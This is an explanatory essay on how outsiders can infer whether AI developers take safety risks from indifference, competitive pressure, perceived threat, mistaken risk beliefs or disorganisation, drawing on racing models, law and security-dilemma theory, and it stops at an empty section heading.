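# Inferring why AI developers take safety risks: indifference, competitive pressure or perceived threat

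## The competing explanations and why it matters which is right

Companies that build advanced AI decide largely for themselves how long to test a system before release, what safeguards to add, what to disclose about its dangers and whether to pause. These choices make up a developer's safety-relevant conduct, meaning anything it does or fails to do that changes the risk its systems pose. When a developer raises the risk, outsiders usually explain it in one of three ways. The company's leaders may give little weight to harm that falls on others (indifference). They may care about the harm but find that if they take precautions, they lose rank or revenue to rivals or put the company's survival at risk (competitive pressure). Or they may believe that a particular rival's victory would be worse than the risk they are taking (perceived threat). Game theorists, scholars of international rivalry,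 lawyers and philosophers of action have all worked on some version of the problem of inferring from outside which explanation is right.

### One act, five explanations

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has always given its testers eight weeks before release to check a new model for dangerous faults and ways people could misuse it. For its newest model, it gives them two weeks and doesn't explain why.

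If the explanation is indifference, Larkfield's leaders know that two weeks of testing will miss faults that eight would have caught, but they don't much mind because most of the damage would fall on other people. Economists call such damage a negative externality. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. A company that does not pay for harm to bystanders will tend to spend too little on preventing it. An indifferent developer would cut the six weeks of testing to save money even if it had no rivals.

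If competitive pressure is the explanation, the same leaders would rather test for eight weeks, and would do so if everyone else did, but a competitor is about to release and the delay may lose them customers for good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes in general terms how one company announces a breakthrough and the others rush out a response, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned. Askell and colleagues treat this as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is sensible for itself and all of them end up with less safety than they would like. Their argument depends on there being a real advantage in coming first, and they concede that there may be none, since later entrants often do better. It also depends on companies preferring to be safer. Their evidence for that is thin (companies have safety teams, and some call for regulation), and all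 three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation.

Under the perceived-threat explanation, Larkfield's leaders accept some danger of their own making to keep one specific rival from winning, not to earn revenue. They think this rival, perhaps a company they consider reckless or one that answers to a hostile government, would do far more damage with the technology than they would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments, suggesting that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. But "unacceptable" is ambiguous. The officials could fear losing their own position or fear what the winner would do, and only the second counts as perceived threat. President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", quoted in Mills's *The trillion-dollar AI safety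 paradox* (2026), is ambiguous in the same way.

Two more explanations compete with these, and an observer who overlooks them will see bad motives where there are none. One is a low risk belief held in good faith, where a risk belief is the developer's estimate of how likely and how large the harm is. Larkfield's engineers may honestly conclude that two weeks is enough because they have automated most of the work, or because they have good grounds for thinking the new model is barely more capable than the last. They can care about strangers as much as anyone and still make the cut, so from outside a low estimate looks very much like indifference.

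The other is plain disorganisation. Training finished six weeks late, nobody moved the launch date, and the testers got whatever time was left. No one at Larkfield weighed safety against speed. Observers seem likely to overlook this possibility. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the political scientist Robert Jervis hypothesised in 1968 that states tend to exaggerate how centralised, disciplined and coordinated other states' behaviour is. Jervis was writing about governments, but people are probably no better at judging large companies.

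Larkfield's cut closely resembles a real case. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called this "reckless" and that OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on near-final models. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One news report therefore contained the material for an accusation of carelessness, an explanation from competition and a claim that the shorter tests were good enough, and none of the people speaking was disinterested.

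More than one explanation can also be true at once. A chief executive who fears a rival's victory can also get rich by preventing it. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, which puts them under pressure to keep producing better models. She also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, on the "conflicted feelings and internal discussion" inside the companies. In most real cases, it is therefore useful to ask how much each motive contributed. A rough test is to consider whether the company would have made the same decision without one of them. If Larkfield would have cut its testing even without competitors, competition does not explain the cut, though it may have been present.

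### Motive, intention, knowledge and responsibility

Arguments about developers often confuse four distinct things. Motive is why the leaders acted, intention is what they aimed at, knowledge is what they foresaw, and responsibility is what others may fairly hold them to account for. Under all five explanations, Larkfield's leaders did not intend to hurt anyone. If they aimed at anything, it was an earlier release.

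Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains that an action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. For example, someone flips a light switch on purpose and unintentionally alerts a burglar. In the same way, Larkfield released early on purpose, and perhaps released a dangerous fault without meaning to. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a harder case. A man pumps water that he knows will poison the people who drink it, and when someone asks why, he replies that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so on Anscombe's definition it does not make the poisoning intentional. She then asks whether people can settle what they intend merely by saying so. Whatever the answer, the pumper is a clear example of how an indifferent developer acts. He foresees the harm without aiming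 at it, and hardly anyone would call him blameless.

People's own accounts of their motives are even weaker evidence. Speaks points out that people who deceive themselves hold false beliefs about why they act, so a sincere chief executive can be wrong about her reasons.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, divides these states of mind more finely, into four grades. People act purposely when the result is their conscious object, and knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. These grades are useful for sorting the five explanations, although Larkfield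 is not on trial. If the explanation is indifference, pressure or threat, the leaders saw a risk and went ahead, so the grade to consider is recklessness. If they believed the risk was low, they were at most negligent. The same is true if the explanation is disorganisation, unless somebody in charge noticed that the test period was shrinking and did nothing.

Motive becomes relevant again when deciding whether a risk was "unjustifiable". Under the Code, the court considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the actor, and a grave and well-founded fear of a rival might justify a risk that a sales target could not. Pressure works as a defence only to this extent. The fact that competitors were closing in explains why Larkfield cut its tests, but it does not show that the gain was worth the danger, that no safer course was open, or that the people exposed should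 have to bear it.

The newer laws on AI follow a similar pattern. Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for infringing the rules "intentionally or negligently". A provider is equally liable to a fine whether it broke the rules out of fear of a rival or to save money. California's SB 53 (2025) forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception therefore does not cover a developer whose optimism was honest but had no sound basis.

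### Who has to judge, and for what

The law can often do without a developer's motive, but others still have reason to try to establish it, mainly because they have to guess what the developer will do next. Jervis starts *Hypotheses on Misperception* from the premise that to decide how to behave, an actor must predict how others will act, and so must form an image of their intentions.

Larkfield's rivals need to understand its motives to decide whether to restrain themselves. If Larkfield is under pressure, an offer to test for eight weeks together may succeed. If it is indifferent, a rival that slows down alone loses its market and gains nothing. Trust here means the probability an observer gives to a rival being willing to restrain itself if others do, and Askell and colleagues list high trust among five conditions that favour cooperation between developers. They also warn that wrongly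 treating companies as driven only by profit "can be self-fulfilling".

Evaluators, the outside specialists who test models and review companies' safety claims, must rely on a firm's word to some degree and have to decide how far. In November 2026 the non-profit METR published a review of the pace of research at Anthropic, based on about eleven weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the company's redactions limited what METR could tell the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: the material was commercially sensitive, and it could have shown others how to go faster. A reader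 of the redacted report cannot tell how much the first reason, which concerns competition, weighed against the second, which concerns safety. Other researchers trust companies less. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, think companies have repeatedly failed to deploy safeguards on models they use internally.

Governments infer why a developer took a safety risk so that they can choose a remedy. Employees do it when they decide whether to stay, and sometimes whether to report their employer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the California law lets employees go to the authorities if they believe a large developer has made materially false statements about its safety framework. Because the law makes an exception for good faith, that belief is partly about somebody's state of mind. Investors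 have a narrower interest, which is whether they will lose money. A company that skipped its tests through disorganisation may do so again, however decent its leaders are.

Suppose Larkfield's main competitor postpones its own release by six months. A developer under competitive pressure returns to eight weeks of testing, while an indifferent one stays at two. A developer acting from perceived threat slows down only if the delayed competitor is the one it fears. One that believes the risk is low changes course when it sees evidence of harm, and a disorganised one varies without any pattern. The remedies also differ. Liability would make the indifferent developer pay for harm to others, while a developer under pressure needs a rule that applies to all developers, and one that feels threatened needs verified assurances about the rival it fears. The developer that believes the risk is low needs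 better evidence, and the disorganised one needs a manager with the power to hold a release.

### Type, signal, race and security dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, supplies a few terms for this kind of reasoning.

A player's type is the set of private characteristics, such as its aims, that others must infer. A developer that would test for eight weeks if its rivals did is a different type from one that never would, but the two look identical when both release after two weeks of testing.

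A signal is an action or statement from which others draw conclusions about the sender's type. OpenAI sent one when it wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it was pacing its development (holding it to a speed at which safety work keeps up, rather than racing at full speed) and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Any type can make a statement, so theorists focus mostly on costly signals, which reveal a type because other types would find them too costly to imitate. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as signals whose senders would suffer politically, reputationally or financially if they backed down, and distinguishes four kinds by how the cost arises. A public commitment makes retreat embarrassing ("tying hands"). Money spent on a testing facility can't be recovered ("sunk costs"). Continuing verification creates expenses later ("installment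 costs"). Investment in models that are easier to interpret costs money now but may earn some of it back ("reducible costs").

*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a simple model of a race, a contest in which speed wins and precaution slows a player down. Reaching the prize takes a fixed number of steps; safe players pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe players skip the cost and move faster. The six weeks Larkfield saved correspond to this extra speed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs, with 1 step for a safe move and 1.5 for an unsafe one. They had registered predictions in advance that a higher risk would make players more careful and that players' general taste for risk would matter, but both failed. Exploratory analysis then showed that people were more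 likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. This gives some support to competitive pressure as a mechanism, though the researchers did not predict the finding and it needs repeating. The experiment has little bearing on indifference, because the penalty for unsafe play fell on the player who chose it, so nobody could be careless with other people's safety.

In a security dilemma, one party's steps to protect itself make others less secure and look aggressive to them. Larkfield hurries because it fears a rival. The rival sees Larkfield abandoning its precautions to get ahead, so it hurries too.

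With these terms, an observer can start with models of races, which show which motives could have produced the same conduct. The next steps are to examine what the developer did and when, to test cases where the explanations predict different conduct, and to consider the signals the developer has sent through pauses, delays and warnings. The observer must also ask whose motive is in question, since a company is many people and may have no single motive. After that, the observer can judge how probable each explanation is and choose a response that does not depend on that judgment being correct.

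## Why the same risky conduct fits several motives: what racing models show

A single equation can represent four of the five explanations for Larkfield's shortened tests. It excludes the fifth, disorganisation, because it describes a choice, and under that explanation Larkfield never chose to shorten the tests. The equation shows why an observer cannot identify the right explanation from the tests alone, and what would have to change before the explanations predicted different conduct.

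### One developer's choice

The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose Larkfield picks a level of safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution its own testers would like). Each unit of safety costs k in salaries and computing time. Safety also slows the company down, so its probability p of finishing ahead of its main rival falls by c per unit of safety. If Larkfield finishes first, it wins a prize, V. If the rival finishes first, Larkfield expects a loss, T, which is zero unless its leaders fear something worse than missing the prize. H is the harm they believe their system could do, and w is the weight they give to that harm. The harm grows with the square of the shortfall in safety, 1 − s, on the assumption that a company drops its least useful precautions first.

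Larkfield then chooses s to make this sum as large as possible:

p(s)(V + T) − T − ks − wH(1 − s)²/2

The part before ks is the chance of winning times V, minus the chance of losing times T, with the terms rearranged. A little more safety costs Larkfield k directly and c(V + T) through its lower chance of winning, and it saves wH(1 − s) in harm. Larkfield does best at the point where the cost and the saving are equal, which gives:

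1 − s = (k + c(V + T)) / (wH)

If the right-hand side comes to more than 1, Larkfield takes no precautions at all.

With k = 0.1, c = 0.1, V = 1, T = 0, and w and H both equal to 1, the shortfall is 0.2, so Larkfield omits a fifth of the precautions. If an observer later finds that the shortfall has risen to 0.4, any one of four changes could explain the rise. The leaders may care half as much about the harm, which halves w. They may care as much as ever but believe that only half as much harm is possible, which halves H. A competitor may have drawn so close that each precaution loses Larkfield three times as much rank, which raises c from 0.1 to 0.3. Or the leaders may have come to dread the rival's victory, which raises T from 0 to 2.

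These four accounts are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict the same conduct, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the conduct alone. Measuring the shortfall more accurately would not help, because the observer would still have one number and six unknowns. Raising V to 3 produces 0.4, just as raising T to 2 does, so an ambitious company and a frightened one can behave identically. A combination of changes can also produce 0.4, for instance if the leaders care a quarter less and precaution lowers the company's rank twice as much.

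The explanations predict different conduct when circumstances change. A regulator might hold every developer to the same test period, so that precaution no longer lowers a developer's rank and c is 0. Larkfield might receive an assurance it believes about the rival, so that T is 0. Or its leaders might see evidence that corrects their estimate of H.

| Explanation | Change from the starting values | Shortfall | With c = 0 | With T = 0 | With H corrected |
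|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | w halved | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Low risk belief | H halved | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Competitive pressure | c raised to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Perceived threat | T raised to 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When safety precautions don't lower a developer's rank, the prize and the threat both drop out of the equation, leaving only the ordinary cost of precaution. Every version of Larkfield then improves, so improvement alone reveals little about its motive. The size of the remaining shortfall reveals more, because it falls to 0.1 if the leaders weigh the full harm but only to 0.2 if they undercount it for either reason. An assurance about the rival reduces the shortfall only if the leaders are acting on a perceived threat, and better evidence reduces it only if they believe the risk is low.

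None of the three changes singles out indifference. An observer has to infer it by elimination, when a shortfall remains under a common rule and evidence does not change it. Even then, a developer that sincerely refuses to believe good evidence would look the same. An observer can also miss a change in how much a developer cares. If Larkfield already takes no precautions, its leaders can come to care 50% more without changing its conduct.

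Askell and colleagues argue that companies' motives other than profit will generally favour responsible development and will rarely push against it. Perceived threat is an exception, and a serious one. Suppose Larkfield's leaders fear what the rival would do to the public rather than to Larkfield. Their loss T is then wD, where D is the damage they expect from the rival, and the shortfall becomes:

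1 − s = (k + cV)/(wH) + cD/H

The last term does not contain w. With D = 2 and the other values as at the start, the shortfall is 0.4. Doubling the leaders' concern for others reduces it only to 0.3, and no amount of concern takes it below 0.2. Leaders who care more about harm from their own system also care more about harm from the rival's, and the effects of these two concerns partly cancel. So a developer that is sufficiently afraid of a rival can take risks with the public because it cares about the public. The equation assumes, but does not show, that this fear is well founded.

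### Hostile teams and what they know

This model treats Larkfield's rival as a fixed danger, but in a real race the rival makes choices too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes what happens when several teams set their safety levels in response to one another.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

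The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s times e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one in n with n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With half the enmity, both teams choose full safety.

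No team in this model is indifferent to disaster, since each ranks it as the worst outcome, yet two such teams still have an even chance of causing one. Enmity plays the role that T did in Larkfield's case, but it covers more than perceived threat. A team may rate a rival's success at 1 − e because it fears what the rival will do or because it wanted to win. The formula is the same either way, much as V and T were interchangeable for Larkfield, so high enmity between two companies is not by itself evidence that either fears the other.

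Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With two teams, µ (how much capability matters) at 2 and e (enmity) at 1, the risk of disaster is zero when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. It rises to 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to compensate by skimping on safety. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to guard against the runner-up, and its safety level equals its lead divided by e. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, it takes a fifth of the precautions it could. Total ignorance is always safest in the model, but private information can be riskier than public information when both capability and enmity matter little. With µ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and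 78% with private.

This means that a developer's conduct can get worse even if its aims haven't changed. Suppose a company with a comfortable lead sees a competitor publish unexpectedly strong results, and cuts its test period the following week. In the model, the same team with the same values would have behaved safely if the competitor had not published, so the timing of the cut doesn't prove fear or greed.

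A developer's position in the race also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, analyses when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for the advantage. In that case, the risk to everyone falls if the laggard draws level. This is plausible, because a state far behind has little to gain from a gamble, while one that is nearly in contention may see no other way to win.

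A fearful developer may therefore show no sign of fear for years. While it is too far behind to win, it behaves as carefully as one that doesn't feel threatened, and it starts taking risks once it has closed part of the gap. An observer who assumes its motive changed at that point will be wrong. The model concerns states developing weapons. The effect is probably weaker among companies, because losing a race does them less harm: they can sell themselves or sell something else.

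*Safety Not Guaranteed* also bears on the explanation that developers take risks because they believe the risk is low. It shows that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can lead them to take more risk, which offsets some of the benefit or even reverses it. Economists call this risk compensation. Larkfield's equation gives an extreme example. Suppose safety research has halved the possible harm H, and the leaders know it. The shortfall rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the expected harm, H(1 − s)²/2, doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. The doubling is an artefact of the squared term, and nobody should expect it in practice. Still, a developer that drops precautions after good news about safety may be responding sensibly and may also leave the public worse off.

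### When profit alone makes firms slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace frontier AI development, and other chief executives soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that want only profit would pace development without a government making them.

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a steady speed g that is slower than racing. As long as the frontier stays at or below the threshold there is no danger. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, which grows or at least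 does not shrink as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whoever was ahead. (In the two-player race game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes over from Fernández Domingos and Han, by contrast, a setback can strike only a winner.)

Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. The firms' behavior depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. Because the hazard varies along the way, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the varying hazard.

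When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a level start is not. This expression is the extra growth in profit each firm gets if both race instead of both pacing. Below it, both firms are better off if they both race than if they both pace, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to pace.

If the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. This higher threshold is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone while its rival keeps racing, so above it a leader does better to slow for a while whatever its rival does.

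Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both firms would earn more if both paced, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race. The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so this region exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's worked examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader slows down until its rival, which never slows, catches up, and then the leader races again. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, so it rejects the slowdown, even though both firms would gain if they could rely on each other.

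Racing therefore does not prove indifference. In the middle region, the same two firms, with the same aims, beliefs and technology, may race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms doubt each other's rationality enough. The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care only about profit, so their racing does not directly show how a firm with a conscience would act. But Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms counted any of society's losses, pacing would be easier to support and there would be fewer cases in which firms always race. A firm that cares somewhat about the public could still be in the middle region with a rival it expects to race.

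Restraint does not prove concern for others either. When the hazard is high, even firms indifferent to others' welfare slow down, because a disaster would end their own profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a similar argument to governments. A country that wins safely receives 1, a country that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and a country that races and wins faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. If W is small, racing gains a country little and exposes it to that risk, so an entirely selfish government could prefer a moratorium. A developer's decision to slow down is therefore evidence that it perceives a risk to itself, but perhaps not that it cares about others.

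Speed is a poor guide to which equilibrium the firms are in. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, so a racing follower may be willing to pace once it draws level. A leader whose capability is already far above the safety threshold may race for ever. Pacing is also harder to sustain the more heavily firms discount future profits, so a company whose investors want results by next year may race where a better-funded one would pace. From outside, the racing company looks careless, though both may care about strangers to the same degree.

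Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy can encourage racing, which appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance keeps teams safe. When a firm develops a model in private, its rival sees its progress only after a delay, once the model is deployed. In the intermediate range, pacing survives only if that delay is short enough. With g at one half, a firm that races unseen for six months builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

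The difference seems to come from timing. Their teams choose once and cannot react to each other, so knowing a rival is close only increases the temptation to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms move continuously, and a firm that can see its rival can respond to a breach by racing too, which discourages breaches. AI companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the second model probably fits them better, except perhaps in a final sprint that they believe will decide the race.

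In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of disaster does not slow developers down, because the catastrophe strikes every player alike and nearly all of the prize goes to the winner. The loss from catastrophe is then the same in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they move. A developer that expected a mild setback would race exactly as hard as one that expected ruin, so we could not infer its beliefs about the risk from its racing. This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because in their model a leader that pauses lowers the risk it faces, whereas a leader has much less reason to pause if its rival will bring on the same catastrophe anyway.

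Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, identify a market size above which firms race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. A company's decision to race therefore does not prove that it expects to gain or that it privately thinks the technology is safe.

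### How much of the speed is competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify how much each force contributes when more than one is at work. He studies the speed of development and holds safety effort fixed, so his results concern haste and don't directly cover skipped tests.

Three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which in the baseline case lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. Gan measures a lab's haste by its "hurdle", the cut in hazard it would need to accept one more month of delay, so a higher hurdle means a hastier lab.

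If one rule set the same research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month. For racing labs it is 8.3%, about 33 times as high. Gan divides the 8.3% into three parts:

- Discounting, the ordinary preference for money sooner, accounts for 0.25 percentage points.
- The hazard externality accounts for 0.50, because each lab counts only its own third of the danger its speed creates.
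- The contest accounts for 7.5, because arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize.

The racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would put 0.06% of it into capability research and finish in 69 months, with about a 6% probability of catastrophe.

All three labs in Gan's model are completely indifferent to the public, because the "others" in Gan's externality are the other two labs and harm to the public does not enter anyone's payoff. Since the model never varies this indifference, the 0.50 and the 7.5 do not measure the separate contributions of indifference and competitive pressure, and they are not evidence that indifference hardly matters. A lab that gave weight to the public would count more of the hazard and accept delay more readily.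 Some of the haste that Gan attributes to the contest would then disappear, even though the contest had not changed.

Gan inferred the contest figure rather than measuring how strongly an early arrival improves a lab's odds. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, worked out what discounting and the externality could explain, and set the strength of the contest to explain the rest. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The contest figure therefore includes anything else that makes labs hurry, such as fear of a particular rival or optimism about the danger. Gan acknowledges this and calls his numbers an illustrative scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

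The amount of competition inferred from the labs' conduct depends heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle at which labs would choose the same research share falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Discounting and the externality still account for 0.75 points, so the contest's part shrinks from 7.5 points to about 1, even though the labs' conduct is identical in the two cases. The more dangerous an analyst thinks the technology is, the more intense the competition they will infer from a lab racing at that speed, without having learned anything new about the lab. This is the same observational equivalence between risk belief and competitive pressure that the Larkfield numbers illustrated with one developer, now in a far more elaborate model.

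How much of the risk is attributed to each force also depends on which one is removed first. If Gan removes the contest first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the externality first, the probability falls to 33%, and then removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the baseline and 44% in the 25% case.

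The same is true of Larkfield's equation. Suppose its leaders care half as much as at the start (w = 0.5) and precaution also loses them three times as much rank (c = 0.3). The shortfall is 0.8. Restoring either value reduces it to 0.4, and restoring the other reduces it to 0.2. Whichever cause the analyst removes first therefore appears to account for two thirds of the improvement. The two causes multiply each other, because leaders who undercount the harm respond more strongly to every pressure to hurry. A statement such as "competition explains most of it" has no definite meaning unless the speaker says what else is held fixed.

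Gan's fit also fails altogether if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In his model, the labs choose one research share and stick to it, so they cannot watch each other and respond as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and takes responsibility for the output.

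Some of his comparisons depend less on the exact split and are useful for judging motives. With everything else unchanged, two racing labs would put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three would put in 50%, and four would go to the 95% limit. The labs care equally in all three cases, so a developer that speeds up after a new competitor enters has not necessarily changed its values. But if each additional lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, research shares can fall as labs join, even while the total risk rises.

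Gan also calculates what happens if one lab slows to the common-rule pace on its own. The other two ease off only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. A lab whose leaders care a great deal about safety might conclude from these figures that slowing alone would lose it the race for a modest gain in safety, but leaders who did not care at all could give the same reason for carrying on.

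## How rivals judge each other's intentions: the security dilemma

Two developers with the same aims may race or proceed more slowly, depending on what each expects the other to do. Often each can see only that the other is hurrying. Governments have long had the same difficulty judging the intentions behind foreign military build-ups, and scholars of international relations have worked out in some detail when a build-up is good evidence of hostile aims.

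### From Herz to Jervis

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced the dilemma to the lack of a government above states, which leads each state to arm to protect itself and its neighbours to arm in response. The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same trap at about the same time, in *History and Human Relations*, but he blamed human nature. In his account, each side feels its own fear vividly and knows it means no harm, but it can't enter into the other side's fear, so it sees no innocent reason for the other side to arm. Butterfield thought this predicament lay behind all war. Herz and Robert Jervis disagreed, and the usual counterexample is Nazi Germany, whose aims were in fact hostile.

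In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two ways to interpret the same arms build-up. In the spiral model, the arming state is afraid, so threats make it arm faster and reassurance may calm it. In the deterrence model, it wants to gain at others' expense, so concessions encourage it and only firmness will stop it. The right response under one model is therefore a mistake under the other. Suppose a rival sees Larkfield cut its testing. If Larkfield is afraid, a public promise by the rival to outspend it will probably make it cut further. If Larkfield is merely ambitious, a unilateral pause by the rival lets it take the market.

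Jervis then argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Together, these two factors give four cases.

| | Outsiders cannot tell the postures apart | Outsiders can tell the postures apart |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states have to arm as aggressors would | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible, and a build-up gives warning of it |
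| Defence has the advantage | A dilemma exists, but each side may be able to feel safe without endangering the other | "Doubly stable" |

An observer trying to infer a state's aims should care most about whether offensive and defensive postures look different. When they do, a state that buys only fortifications shows something about what it wants. When they look alike, peaceful and aggressive states buy the same things, so an observer can't tell them apart by their purchases. Whether attack or defense has the advantage affects how frightened a peaceful state ought to be, and what people believe about this can matter as much as the truth. Before 1914, European strategists thought that attack had the advantage. The war proved them wrong, but their belief had already made Britain and Germany more afraid of each other.

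Charles Glaser added a distinction between security-seeking states, which want to keep what they have, and greedy states, which would expand even if they were perfectly safe. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), he also allowed for states that are both greedy and insecure. Reassuring such a state removes only some of its reasons for arming. Asking whether a state would expand even if it were safe is much like asking whether Larkfield would have cut its testing if it had no competitors.

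John Mearsheimer and other "offensive realists" reply that a state can never be sure of another's intentions, so it has to prepare for bad ones. But a state can learn something about those intentions without becoming certain. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) treats the spiral as a problem of rational inference under uncertainty. On this view, arming is evidence of greed only to the extent that greedy states are more likely to arm than security-seeking ones. If frightened states arm just as readily, a build-up reveals nothing about aims. The same build-up can therefore be strong evidence of greed in a calm decade but almost no evidence in a tense one.

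### A trust game

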